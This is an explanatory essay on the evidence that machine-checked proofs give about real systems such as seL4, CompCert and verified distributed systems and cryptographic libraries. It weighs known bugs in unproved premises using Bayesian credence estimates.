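In many seL4 systems, engineers decide in advance which capabilities each program gets, using frameworks such as Microkit or CAmkES. A program in such a system can do little with the caches, so the assessor might put r at 0.95. The credence in C is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995. In another system, programs can claim memory and create threads as they run. If the assessor puts r at 0.5 for that system, the credence in C is 0.95.

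In July 2026 the assessor learns that the cache premise was false in every earlier version. For an old kernel, a drops to zero and the credence in C drops to r, which is 0.95 for the first system and 0.5 for the second. The details of the fault also change r. To cause the crash, a program needs enough authority to map and unmap memory in a particular order. The frameworks don't give their components that authority, so the fault poses almost no threat to the first system. In the second, any program with the right capabilities can crash the machine, so r for the old kernel is close to zero if the owners don't trust all of those programs.

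Upgrading removes the fault but shouldn't return *a* to 0.9, because an earlier cache fault was found in 2024, and two faults in two years suggest there may be a third.

The record is worse for the premises as a whole. The cache crash affected 32-bit Arm kernels without hypervisor mode, and the register fault affected 32-bit and 64-bit Arm kernels with hypervisor mode. Together, the two faults affected all the verified Arm configurations, and both existed before anyone had verified a 64-bit Arm kernel. So until July 2026, the proof for every verified Arm kernel depended on at least one false premise. Anyone who had been 99 per cent sure of A, the claim that all the premises were true, was wrong about every one of these kernels.

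Of the three faults in the table that lay in a premise, one could crash the kernel, one exposed old data only within a single security domain, and one allowed a precisely timed change to a single register. The x86 fault let a program take over the kernel, but none of these three did. This is some evidence that r is high, at least for systems that hand out few capabilities. An assessor who puts a at only 0.3 for the current release and r at 0.95 still has a credence of 0.965 in C, most of which comes from cases in which the proof does not strictly apply.

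### A premise known to be false

The confidentiality proof has an extra premise, that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. seL4's developers write of this premise, "We know this not to be the case."

The channels missing from the model involve time. Suppose two programs take turns on one processor. When the first reads its memory, it pushes some of the second program's data out of the cache. If the second program then times its own reads, the pattern of slow ones can reveal which parts of memory the first program used, which may depend on a secret key. Neither program has read anything it shouldn't, and the model includes neither the cache nor a clock that could distinguish slow reads from fast ones.

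With this premise included, a is zero, so P(C | K) for the broad claim that secrets cannot leak at all is r, which is low if hostile programs share a processor with valuable secrets. The proof is useful for the narrower claim that secrets do not leak through the kernel's own storage. That claim doesn't need the false premise, so its credence can be high. However, the theorem only keeps information from flowing between the security domains that the system's designers define, not between every pair of threads.

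Whether the narrower claim is enough depends on the use. An aircraft's designers may worry mainly about attackers changing its commands. That is a matter of integrity, and the integrity proof doesn't need the false premise. The company Neutrality is building a cloud service on seL4 that will run different customers' sensitive workloads on the same hardware. Its customers have more reason to worry about timing and would need separate evidence about it.

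*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes time protection, a technique that an operating system could use to close such channels. The system gives programs separate parts of the larger caches. When it switches between programs, it clears the state held in the processor core, then waits until a fixed time has passed so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

### The helicopter trial

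The strongest test of seL4 in a real machine was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2013 a team of professional attackers broke into the software of the Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous Boeing helicopter, and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and sends instructions to a separate flight computer. They put the old software in a virtual machine on top of seL4 and split it into partitions. Next, they rewrote the most important parts, including the encryption, in a language that rules out many kinds of crash. The camera software, which they expected to have vulnerabilities, stayed on ordinary Linux in its own partition.

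The attackers had all the code and documentation for the new system, and the engineers gave them full control of the camera's partition from the start, but they couldn't break out of it. In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter stayed on course and the pilot never touched the controls.

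This is valuable evidence about the premises that a proof can't provide. The attack ran on real hardware, with the real boot code and caches, so a false premise could have let the attackers out. How much their failure should raise confidence depends on how likely they were to find a hole if there was one. Suppose the credence that the partition was secure was 0.9 beforehand, and the attackers had an even chance of finding any hole. Their failure then raises the credence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.95. The cache fault that survived in every version until 2026 shows that skilled people can miss things.

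The trial is weaker evidence of what the proof contributed, because between 2013 and 2017 the engineers changed the architecture, the programming language and the handling of commands from the ground, as well as the kernel. The argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was also still informal. To measure the effect of the proof, DARPA would have needed a second helicopter with the same partitions on an unverified microkernel, and that helicopter might have survived the attack too.

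## The CompCert compiler

In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah published the results of testing eleven C compilers with the same tool. One of them, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof of correctness, so the results offer a rough comparison between software with such a proof and software without one. CompCert's developers, led by Xavier Leroy at the French research institute Inria, wrote the compiler from scratch along with its proof.

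### What the theorem guarantees

If CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. This is roughly the theorem as stated in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), and each part of it limits the guarantee.

Observable behaviour means whether the program stops normally, stops on an error or runs forever, together with the sequence of its inputs and outputs. For the shutdown controller, this includes reading the thermometer and signalling the relay. It doesn't include timing, so compiled code that sends the right signal ten seconds late still satisfies the theorem.

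The theorem also applies only when compilation succeeds. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so a crash of CompCert itself doesn't contradict it. Such a crash inconveniences the programmer but puts no wrong code into the plant.

The C standard uses the term "undefined behaviour" for errors such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array. After such an error, a compiled program may do anything. Leroy (2016) explains in *Formally verifying a compiler* that CompCert's guarantee is slightly stronger than the standard requires, because the compiled code must still perform all the inputs and outputs that come before the error. The theorem guarantees nothing after the error, so someone must show separately that the source has no such errors. Programmers can make this premise true, unlike a premise about the processor.

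Compiled code can have "the same behaviour" as its source in more than one way, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. For example, if an expression adds the results of two functions that each print a letter, either letter may come first. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) requires only that the compiled code does one of the things the source allows.

To know exactly what the developers proved, readers have to read the definitions behind the theorem. Leroy counts 2,500 lines for the meaning of C, 400 for assembly language and 4,500 for supporting material such as memory and arithmetic. Readers don't have to read the roughly 10,000 lines of the compiler that the proof covers. The proof therefore replaces trust in those lines with trust in about 7,400 lines of definitions, which change less often and are also used and tested by other projects.

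### Which stages the proof covers

CompCert translates a program in 20 steps, through 11 intermediate languages. The developers proved 15 of the steps separately in the proof assistant Coq and then joined the proofs together. The whole proof was about 100,000 lines long by 2016 and took six person-years. The table groups the steps into stages, as they stood that year.

| Stage | What happens | Proved correct? |
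|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | An outside tool inserts shared files and expands abbreviations | No |
| Parsing | CompCert works out the grammatical structure of the text | Mostly |
| Elaboration | It assigns types and rewrites some features of C in terms of others | No |
| Front end | It fixes the order of evaluation and makes conversions between types explicit | Yes |
| Back end | It selects instructions, optimises the code and assigns registers | Yes |
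| Expansion and printing | It expands composite instructions and writes out assembly text | No |
| Assembling and linking | Outside tools turn the text into an executable file | No, but a separate tool can check the result on PowerPC processors |

Part of the back end is unproved code that nobody has to trust. The algorithm that assigns variables to registers is complicated, so the developers wrote it in an ordinary programming language and proved that a checker for its results is correct. If the algorithm makes a bad assignment, the checker rejects it and the compilation fails.

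### The Csmith study

The Utah researchers wrote a program called Csmith that generates random C programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes how it avoids all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard and 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves open. Each generated program therefore has only one correct result, which it prints as a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

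"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Of the bugs, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, both widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release.

The researchers found six faults in CompCert's front end, in parts that the proof did not yet cover, and each made the compiler produce wrong code. In one case a function returned 0 instead of 1 because CompCert ignored the sign of a number in a comparison. Two more faults came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler rejected numbers that were too large, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

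| Where the bugs were | GCC | LLVM | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Middle (most optimisations) | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end | 17 | 74 | 2 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 | A handful of crashes |

Six of CompCert's eight located faults were in the front end and none were in the middle, whereas GCC's bugs were mostly in the middle, with none in the front end. This difference is weaker evidence for the proof than it looks, because the numbers are small. About 53 per cent of the LLVM bugs with a known location were outside the middle. If each CompCert fault independently had the same chance of being outside the middle, all eight would fall there about 0.6 per cent of the time. But the six front-end faults resembled one another, and so did the two PowerPC faults. If each group counts as one independent mistake, the chance rises to 28 per cent.

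The long search that followed is better evidence. Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover more of the front end, including C's implicit conversions between number types. Yang and colleagues then spent about six processor-years testing the new development version and found no wrong code. Their largest experiment on GCC and LLVM, which ran a million programs through 21 compiler versions, used at most about 2.3 processor-years. The commercial compilers had all produced wrong code within a few hours of testing.

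### How far the comparison can go

This is the closest thing to a controlled test of how much a proof improves a compiler's reliability. The same researchers used the same tool to test compilers with and without a proof, and the unproved parts of CompCert served as a second control. The tests found bugs in CompCert's unproved front end, so its developers' care is unlikely to be the only reason the proved parts did better.

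But the proof is not the only difference between CompCert and GCC. CompCert is also smaller and performs fewer optimisations, so it has fewer places for bugs. Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, though, because TCC, a compiler that barely optimises at all, was much buggier than GCC or LLVM. And the GCC source file with the most bugs handles constant folding (doing arithmetic on known numbers during compilation), which CompCert does too.

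Csmith also left out large parts of C, including floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamic memory allocation, and its programs look nothing like the code in a shutdown controller. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) describes a dispute between people who think every compiler bug found by fuzzing could eventually cause serious harm and others who doubt that the bugs are worth fixing. Yang and colleagues point out that application programmers independently ran into at least eight of the wrong-code bugs the team had reported. So some of the bugs matter, but eight is a small share of the total.

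Testing and repair can also greatly reduce compiler errors without a proof. On the researchers' random programs, the rate of wrong-code errors fell from about 0.2 per cent in LLVM 1.9 to 0.0002 per cent in LLVM 2.8, and each bug cost them less than $1,000 to find. These rates somewhat overstate LLVM's improvement, because its developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found.

Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later tested CompCert again, running a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through version 2.1. CompCert made no mistakes. With their optimisers switched off, GCC made one mistake in the two million programs, and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, made none. A compiler that mistranslates one program in a million would still translate a million programs without a mistake more than a third of the time, so this test can't rank the three.

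The proof makes more difference when speed matters. CompCert's code ran at least twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code on PowerPC and Arm processors. Regehr says that GCC and Clang with their optimisers on would have mistranslated a few of the million programs. There would therefore have been little doubt for a proof to remove with the optimisers off, and more with them on.

Coq had already checked the proof's reasoning, so the clean test runs mainly raise confidence in its premises, which the proof itself could not support. One such premise is that CompCert's definitions of C and assembly language match the real languages. The tests support these premises only for the features that Csmith uses.

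### Faults outside the proof

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs found in CompCert over the years, and none was in the verified parts. They say that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. Fewer people use CompCert, so some of that gap may be due to bugs that nobody has found yet.

The proof checker seems to be the smallest concern. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but for one to cause harm in CompCert, the developers would have had to trigger it by accident, fail to notice, and end up proving a false claim about code that also passed its tests.

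A few faults concerned the source language. In one, a program had two arrays with the same name, one with three elements outside a function and one with four inside it. The function then declared a third array of the same size as the inner one, but CompCert used the outer array's size and reserved three bytes instead of four. Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, gives the risk of such disagreements over the meaning of C as a reason for not using CompCert. Its definition of C might differ from the one in seL4's proofs, and the two theorems could not then be combined.

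Models of the target processor can be wrong even when they follow the manual. One version of CompCert targets the KVX, a processor with an instruction that returns 0 when a program reads from an invalid address. The developers put that rule into their model. But an address just past the end of a variable is invalid in C and usually valid to the processor, which then returns whatever is stored there. The developers corrected the model to allow any result from an invalid read.

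Most of the faults were in the last unproved stage, where CompCert expands composite instructions and prints them as text. It printed the arguments of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. The KVX version printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result for every bit, until its developers found the error by testing it with random programs. A more serious fault, in the routine for copying blocks of memory, produced wrong code for four kinds of processor, and neither the assembler nor the linker reported an error.

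Some false premises did no harm. Composite instructions often use a spare register for intermediate results, and the specification has to list every register they overwrite. Monniaux and Boulmé found several omissions from these lists. None could lead to wrong code, because CompCert never kept anything important in the missing registers. But on two kinds of processor, a common optimisation would have kept a function's return address in one of them. If a developer had added that optimisation, every proof would still have gone through, but the compiled programs would have been wrong. With a false premise like this, a change to the compiler can reduce r from nearly 1 to something much lower without causing any proof to fail.

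Monniaux and Boulmé think that specialists focus on the wrong risks. Researchers pay much attention to Coq's axioms and to the tool that turns Coq definitions into a runnable program, but most of the faults came from tedious code that nobody had tested systematically. They recommend checking the assembly model against real hardware first. That seems right, although the axioms also caused some problems.

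### A program that printed 2 instead of 0

Programmers usually divide a large program into several files, compile each one separately and then link the results. CompCert allowed this from early on, but until 2016 its theorem covered only programs compiled as a single file. In *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, Kang, Kim and colleagues set out to extend the proof to several files and, while doing so, found a bug in version 2.4.

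Their example has two files. The first defines a number x and declares a pointer p, a variable that holds a memory address. Under this declaration, p never changes and another file may define it. The program sets x to 1, writes 0 to the address in p, and prints x + x. The second file sets p to the address of x, so writing to that address changes x to 0, and the program should print 0.

CompCert printed 2, for the following reasons:

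1. While compiling the first file, CompCert saw a constant pointer with no initial value.
2. In a program with only one file, nothing could ever give that pointer a value, so CompCert's analysis treated it as uninitialised.
3. An uninitialised pointer can't hold the address of x, so the analysis concluded that writing through p left x unchanged.
4. The optimiser then took x to be 1 and replaced x + x with 2.

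Step 2 is correct only for a whole program. The theorem was true all along, but its premise was that CompCert compiles the entire program at once, and many users broke that premise every day. More random testing with Csmith would not have exposed the bug, because Csmith generates each test program as a single file.

To repair the proof, Kang and colleagues had to show that the compiler's analyses are monotone, meaning that an analysis of only part of a program may yield fewer conclusions but never wrong ones. The analysis of constants failed this condition, which is how they found the bug. CompCert 2.5 fixed it by ignoring the declaration that a variable is constant when another file may define that variable.

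The rest took surprisingly little work. Of the compiler's 19 passes, 13 handle each file independently, so their old proofs carried over almost unchanged. The whole extension took less than two person-months and made the proof 2 or 3 per cent longer. With that amount of work, the developers could have removed a premise that had been false for many of their users for years.

The same work revealed a false axiom. CompCert converts some decimal numbers to long integers by calling a helper function from its library. The axiom was that the program being compiled never defines a function with the helper's name, but no code checked this. Kang and colleagues wrote a program that defined one, and it printed 3 instead of 5. The C standard reserves such names, so the program was at fault, and CompCert was technically allowed to produce code that printed anything. Monniaux and Boulmé report no bugs from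 axioms about outside code, which is hard to reconcile with this case unless they count only faults in compiling programs that follow the standard.

### Later proofs and later faults

Kang and colleagues report that CompCert's official proof has covered separate compilation since version 2.7, released in June 2016. The proof still assumes that CompCert compiled all the files. Song, Cho and colleagues have extended it to programs that mix C with handwritten assembly code, and other researchers have verified an assembler for x86 processors, but both groups did this in separate versions of CompCert. In the main version, the proof now covers bit-fields, variables that take up only a few bits, which unproved code used to handle.

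New faults continue to appear in the places where earlier ones were found. In its release notes for *CompCert v3.11*, AbsInt, the company that sells the compiler, lists an error in the model of how RISC-V processors convert certain floating-point values. In February 2026, *CompCert 3.17* fixed errors in the elaboration of C's switch statements and in arithmetic that the compiler does before the program runs. Random testing also helps with the proved parts, because it finds valid programs on which CompCert stops with an internal error. The theorem permits these failures, but they may still be a problem for a programmer with a deadline. Leroy thanked Regehr for several such programs.

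Certification authorities have begun to accept the compiler as evidence. Another paper, *CompCert*, describes using the compiler to gain certification credit for a safety-critical application under IEC 60880, a standard for software in nuclear power plants. The project's website reports that the compiler qualified in March 2026 for use with a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. The computer's developers could claim credit towards compliance with aviation standards for using the compiler.

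An inspector who compiles the shutdown controller with CompCert should assume that some premise about the compiler is false, since almost every release corrects one. For the compiler as a whole, a is therefore close to zero. But a fault in printing a rare instruction doesn't affect programs that never use it. If the inspector thinks that 30 faults remain outside the proof, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of affecting a page of ordinary code, the chance that any of them affects the page is at most 0.003, so r is at least 0.997. The inspector could reduce the doubt further by reading the page's assembly code, which takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on the compiler.

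## Verified distributed systems

seL4 and CompCert each run on a single computer. A distributed system runs on several, which exchange messages over a network that can lose, repeat or reorder them. Many online services keep copies of their data on several machines in this way, so that the data survive if one machine fails. The protocols that keep the copies in agreement are hard to implement correctly, which makes them a natural subject for proof. But such a proof has to assume a good deal about networks and disks.

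*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes that had machine-checked proofs.

- IronFleet is a library that keeps copies of a server in step, using a protocol called MultiPaxos. Its developers set out to prove that it keeps making progress and that it is linearizable, meaning that clients get the same answers as if a single server handled one request at a time.
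- Verdi does the same job with another protocol, Raft. Its proof covers linearizability but not progress. Verdi also saves its data to disk and recovers after a crash, using code outside the proof.
- Chapar stores values under keys and guarantees causal consistency, which is weaker than linearizability. A client that can see an effect, such as a reply, must also be able to see its cause.

The researchers read the code and specifications, and they ran the servers with a tool that duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and faked errors from the operating system. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs.

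### Where the bugs were

Each system has a thin layer of unproved code, the shim layer, that connects the proved code to the operating system. It sends packets, reads requests and writes files, and it contained most of the bugs.

| Place | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | A faulty program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | A faulty program could pass, or the prover could not run |
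| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | Crashes, lost data or wrong answers |
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The bug in IronFleet's specification concerned repeated requests. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so a server may receive "add one to the counter" twice. IronFleet's code recognises the second copy and ignores it, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this check, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that linearizability, as they understood it, doesn't rule out repeats, and they added a comment to say so. A programmer who expected the usual guarantee that repeats are ignored would still have been relying on a false premise.

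The worst tool bug was in NuBuild, the program that ran IronFleet's verifier on each file and read the results. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed its normal summary, which showed no errors, and then a second message saying that the prover had crashed. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so it reported success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood, and went on to build it. The crash occurred in practice because IronFleet packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, and the prover failed on starting.

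One of Chapar's shim bugs shows how a false premise about the network can break a proved property:

1. A client stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request".
2. A second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key.
3. The network delivers the first client's original update again, and a server puts "NA" back.
4. A third client now sees the reply but not the request.

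Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its shim layer used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. The developers correctly replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model assumes.

Verdi's shim had a similar bug in how it wrote to disk. It saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely written, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi also crashed in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function listed the requests that a recovering server had missed, and when there were more than 500,000 it ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

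### No bugs in the proved protocols

None of the 16 bugs was a protocol bug, although the researchers had looked specifically for those. They also counted protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra) and found 12, with at least one in each system.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A proved component can violate its proved property only if the code contains a mistake and a second mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a failure.

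Finding no bugs in the three protocols is good evidence for the proofs, but not overwhelming. If each protocol had contained a bug and the researchers had an even chance of finding each one, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance of finding none. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, include a similar caveat, reporting no bugs in the verified components "as far as we know".

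Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug counts directly, because the unverified systems were mostly far larger, had many users to report faults, and included features that the verified prototypes lacked. Protocol bugs also made up only 12 of the 555 reports, so a proof of the protocol alone would have prevented few of the reported faults. Another 46 reports concerned communication, recovery and logging, the kind of work a shim layer does, and 390 concerned storage on single machines and management tools.

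The 16 bugs don't give a failure rate either. Calculating one would require knowing how often the triggering conditions arise in service, and these systems were prototypes. Their developers may have given the unproved parts less care than a company would give a product. Three systems are also a small sample, and nobody built the same three without proofs for comparison.

The premises failed at the boundary between proved code and everything else. All of the bugs found were there, in components that typically had only a few hundred lines. This partly reflects where the researchers looked, since they did not search the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier.

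### The comparison at equal cost

In April 2017, engineers discussed the paper on a mailing list about system safety, in a thread called *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Faria (2017) complained that an earlier message had cited the 16 bugs but not mentioned that none were found in the protocols. Jones (2017), who had sent that message, replied that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, rather than with unverified ones, and asked, "Given X resources, which technique produces the most reliable software?"

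This is a strong objection to using the study to justify paying for proofs. The bugs in Cassandra show what remains after ordinary development, but not what would remain if a team had put the resources for a proof into testing. The objection is weaker for an inspector who already has a finished proof and only has to decide how much to trust the system.

There is some evidence on Jones's question, most of it old. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for helicopters. The company Praxis wrote the software and recorded the faults that each phase of the work uncovered. The percentages below come from an earlier conference paper by King and colleagues, *The Value of Verification*.

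| Phase | Share of faults found (%) | Share of effort (%) | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Unit tests | 16 | 25 | 0.6 |

By this measure, proofs about the specification were ten times as efficient as unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The specification proofs had the advantage of coming first, when there were the most faults to find. The code proofs came after much of the testing, so the table probably understates their efficiency. King and colleagues did not compare how serious the faults were, and they admit that one project with 330 faults can't settle the matter.

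A fairer comparison comes from two groups that worked on the same specification, with similar effort over the same period. The engineers proving properties of it found 50 faults, while the team writing test cases from it found four. King and colleagues think that writing proofs forced people to understand the specification more deeply. However, testing later found faults in two critical calculations that the proofs could not have revealed, because the proof model didn't treat rounding precisely.

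These figures omit the faults that people missed, which are the ones a user cares about. In *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, Hall reports 0.04 defects per thousand lines of delivered code for one Praxis project. He compares this with averages for companies on a standard five-level scale of process discipline, which range from 7.5 at the lowest level to 1.05 at the highest. The 26-fold advantage over the best group is impressive, but it comes from a single project, and the comparison doesn't hold cost equal. Tian (2014), in *Empirical Software Engineering*, summarises a study by Pfleeger and Hatton with a more mixed result. Code developed with formal methods had a similar record to other code before delivery, but a better one in unit testing and after delivery. It also consisted of simple, independent components, which may account for some of the benefit.

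The US National Security Agency once funded a comparison closer to Jones's experiment. It gave two companies the same funding and deadlines to build a secure card-entry system. One used a mature conventional process, and the other used formal methods and automatic code generation. Neither system met the agency's reliability targets.

AI agents now make such trials much cheaper. The blog post *agentic testing* (September 2026) had agents write a program for Zstd, a data-compression format, under 26 instructions. Some told the agents to use a particular formal tool, others a testing method, and one gave no advice. Each instruction got 80 runs at each of two levels of effort, and the post compared cost with the share of runs that passed every hidden test. The formal tools did not outperform the alternatives, and giving no advice worked better than most instructions. But the agents mostly proved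 properties that had little to do with the likely bugs, and they were nearly as clumsy with the testing methods. The result therefore shows how well those agents used the tools, and is little evidence of what skilled users could do with them.

### Later studies of verified software

Verified cryptographic libraries have had far more use than the three prototypes. Firefox and Linux include code from HACL\*, which its developers generate from 245,000 lines of verified source. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reviews nine years of bugs in the project. Twice the developers found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code, for example in how it ordered bytes on machines that the developers hadn't tested. The connecting code is little more than 1 per cent of the size of the generated code.

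Bhargavan also helps to develop a newer library, libcrux, and wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. The company's researcher Nadim Kobeissi had just published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries, and the list later grew to thirteen. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) places nine of them in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine, another mistake in byte order, caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four included a wrong constant and a false proof about how the library converts data to bytes.

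The dispute is partly about what counts as verified code. If a specification contains a wrong constant, a program can meet it and still be broken, and its developers can say that the proof held. For an assessor, the bug counts as a false premise either way. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in how well they documented what their proofs covered and whether they re-ran the proofs automatically. An assessor can check these practices before knowing about the bugs.

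A second paper by Kobeissi (2026), *Verification Facade*, concerns the tool that translates libcrux's source code into the prover's language. It identifies three kinds of mismatch between the source and the translation, any of which could mean that a correct proof applies to code slightly different from the original.

The pattern that Fonseca and colleagues found has also appeared in software written by AI. Ten agents built lean-zip, a compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using another AI agent to attack the library in April 2026. The author first removed the theorems, in case the agent stopped searching because the code was verified. More than 105 million test runs exposed no memory errors in the library's own code, but they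 exposed one in the software that runs every Lean program, as well as a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs.

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found the serious tool bugs outside the core of the verifier, but more recent bugs have affected the core as well. In July 2026, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a bug in Lean's kernel, its core proof checker, that could let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Three days later, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it, and another researcher traced the trick to a kernel bug. A second checker therefore adds less assurance than it seems to if it can share a weakness with the first. An honest team is unlikely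 to hit such a bug by accident, but anyone who accepts proofs from strangers should take the risk seriously, because the danger comes mainly from people who set out to deceive the checker.

Unverified distributed systems still have many bugs in their core logic. *Specula* (2026) presents a tool that writes formal models of existing code and searches them for errors. The tool found 249 bugs in 48 concurrent and distributed systems, 207 of them new. Its developers had reported 89, and the systems' maintainers had confirmed 68. Running the same tool on Verdi, IronFleet and Chapar would give a better comparison than the one from 2017, because the search would be the same for verified and unverified systems.

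### Estimating the credence in the premises

An assessor of a newly verified distributed database needs a starting value for a, the credence that all the premises are true, and can begin with how earlier projects turned out. In all three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, at least one premise was false. Suppose the assessor begins with a uniform prior, which treats every possible success rate for such projects as equally likely. If s of n earlier projects had only true premises, the credence that the next one will is

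a = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no successes in three projects, a is 1/5, or 0.2. Counting seL4's verified Arm kernels and CompCert as two more failures lowers a to 1/7, or 0.14.

With so little data, the answer depends on how the assessor counts. The premises about the specification held in one of the three systems, those about the tools in two, and those about the shim layer in one. The same rule gives credences of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. If the three kinds of premise are independent, the credence that all of them hold is about 0.10, half the earlier figure.

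The uniform prior also strongly influences the result, because no project in the record succeeded. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) contrasts such priors with a method that uses only the limited beliefs an assessor is willing to state and derives the least favourable conclusion they allow. For these three projects, that conclusion would be a zero chance of getting all the premises right, because the record is what we would expect if no project ever did.

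A more relevant record would help assessors more than a better formula. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. An assessor could use a developer's previous verified products in the same way, but would need to know how many premises turned out true as well as how many failed. Bhargavan, for example, reports two faulty specifications in HACL\* but not the total number of specifications. It is also unclear how good people are at such estimates. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposed an experiment to test a theory of certification that starts from assessors' confidence that software has no faults.

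The shutdown controller needs a different starting value than a database does, because it has no network or disk and its interface is tiny. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved parts of the three systems, had no shim bugs, so an inspector could reasonably start with more confidence in the controller's shim. None of these studies covers thermometers, so the inspector should use the plant's calibration records for those.

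The same bugs help estimate r, the chance that the system is safe even if a premise is false. None of the five bugs in specifications and tools made the existing servers misbehave. For example, IronFleet's code correctly ignored repeated requests even though its specification didn't require this. All 11 shim bugs could cause crashes or wrong behaviour, though some only in rare conditions. An assessor should therefore set r higher for a doubtful premise about the specification or the tools than for one about the shim layer, at least until the code changes.

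Testing can change a, the credence that the premises are true, substantially. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the boundary around proved code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. It would probably do worse on a new system, since they designed it with those bugs in mind. Suppose the assessor starts with a at 0.2 and thinks that similar tests would expose four in five systems with a false premise. If the new database passes, a rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.56. If the assessor also gives any false premise the tests missed a 0.9 chance of being harmless, the credence that the database is safe is 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.9, or about 0.96.

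## Proofs of the wrong statement

In the verified distributed systems, most problems occurred where proved code met unproved code. A proof can also fail to ensure safety when every component works, because the engineers proved something other than what people needed. Operators can test a thermometer in boiling water, but no instrument can check whether a formal specification matches what the plant's owners intended.

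Rushby thinks this is generally the main hazard in formal specification. He mentions an exercise in which researchers ran the first automated checks on a set of specifications written in the notation Z, some from industry. Most had flaws. But an error in a specification does harm only if the proof uses it. Other people have found flaws in some of Rushby's own specifications, but none invalidated a theorem he had claimed.

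### Empty proofs

Suppose an engineer working on the shutdown controller types 27,850 instead of 2,785 for the threshold. The specification now requires the program to switch the trip output on if the input is 27,850 or more. The converter has only 4,096 steps, so the input never gets that high, and every program meets the specification, including one that does nothing. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, and the prover correctly reports success.

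Contradictory axioms have a similar effect. Suppose the engineers replace the converter but forget to delete the description of the old one. One axiom now maps 500.3 kelvin to 2,785 and another maps it to 2,610, which implies that 2,785 equals 2,610. Ordinary logic allows a proof of anything from a contradiction, including both that the controller trips in time and that it doesn't.

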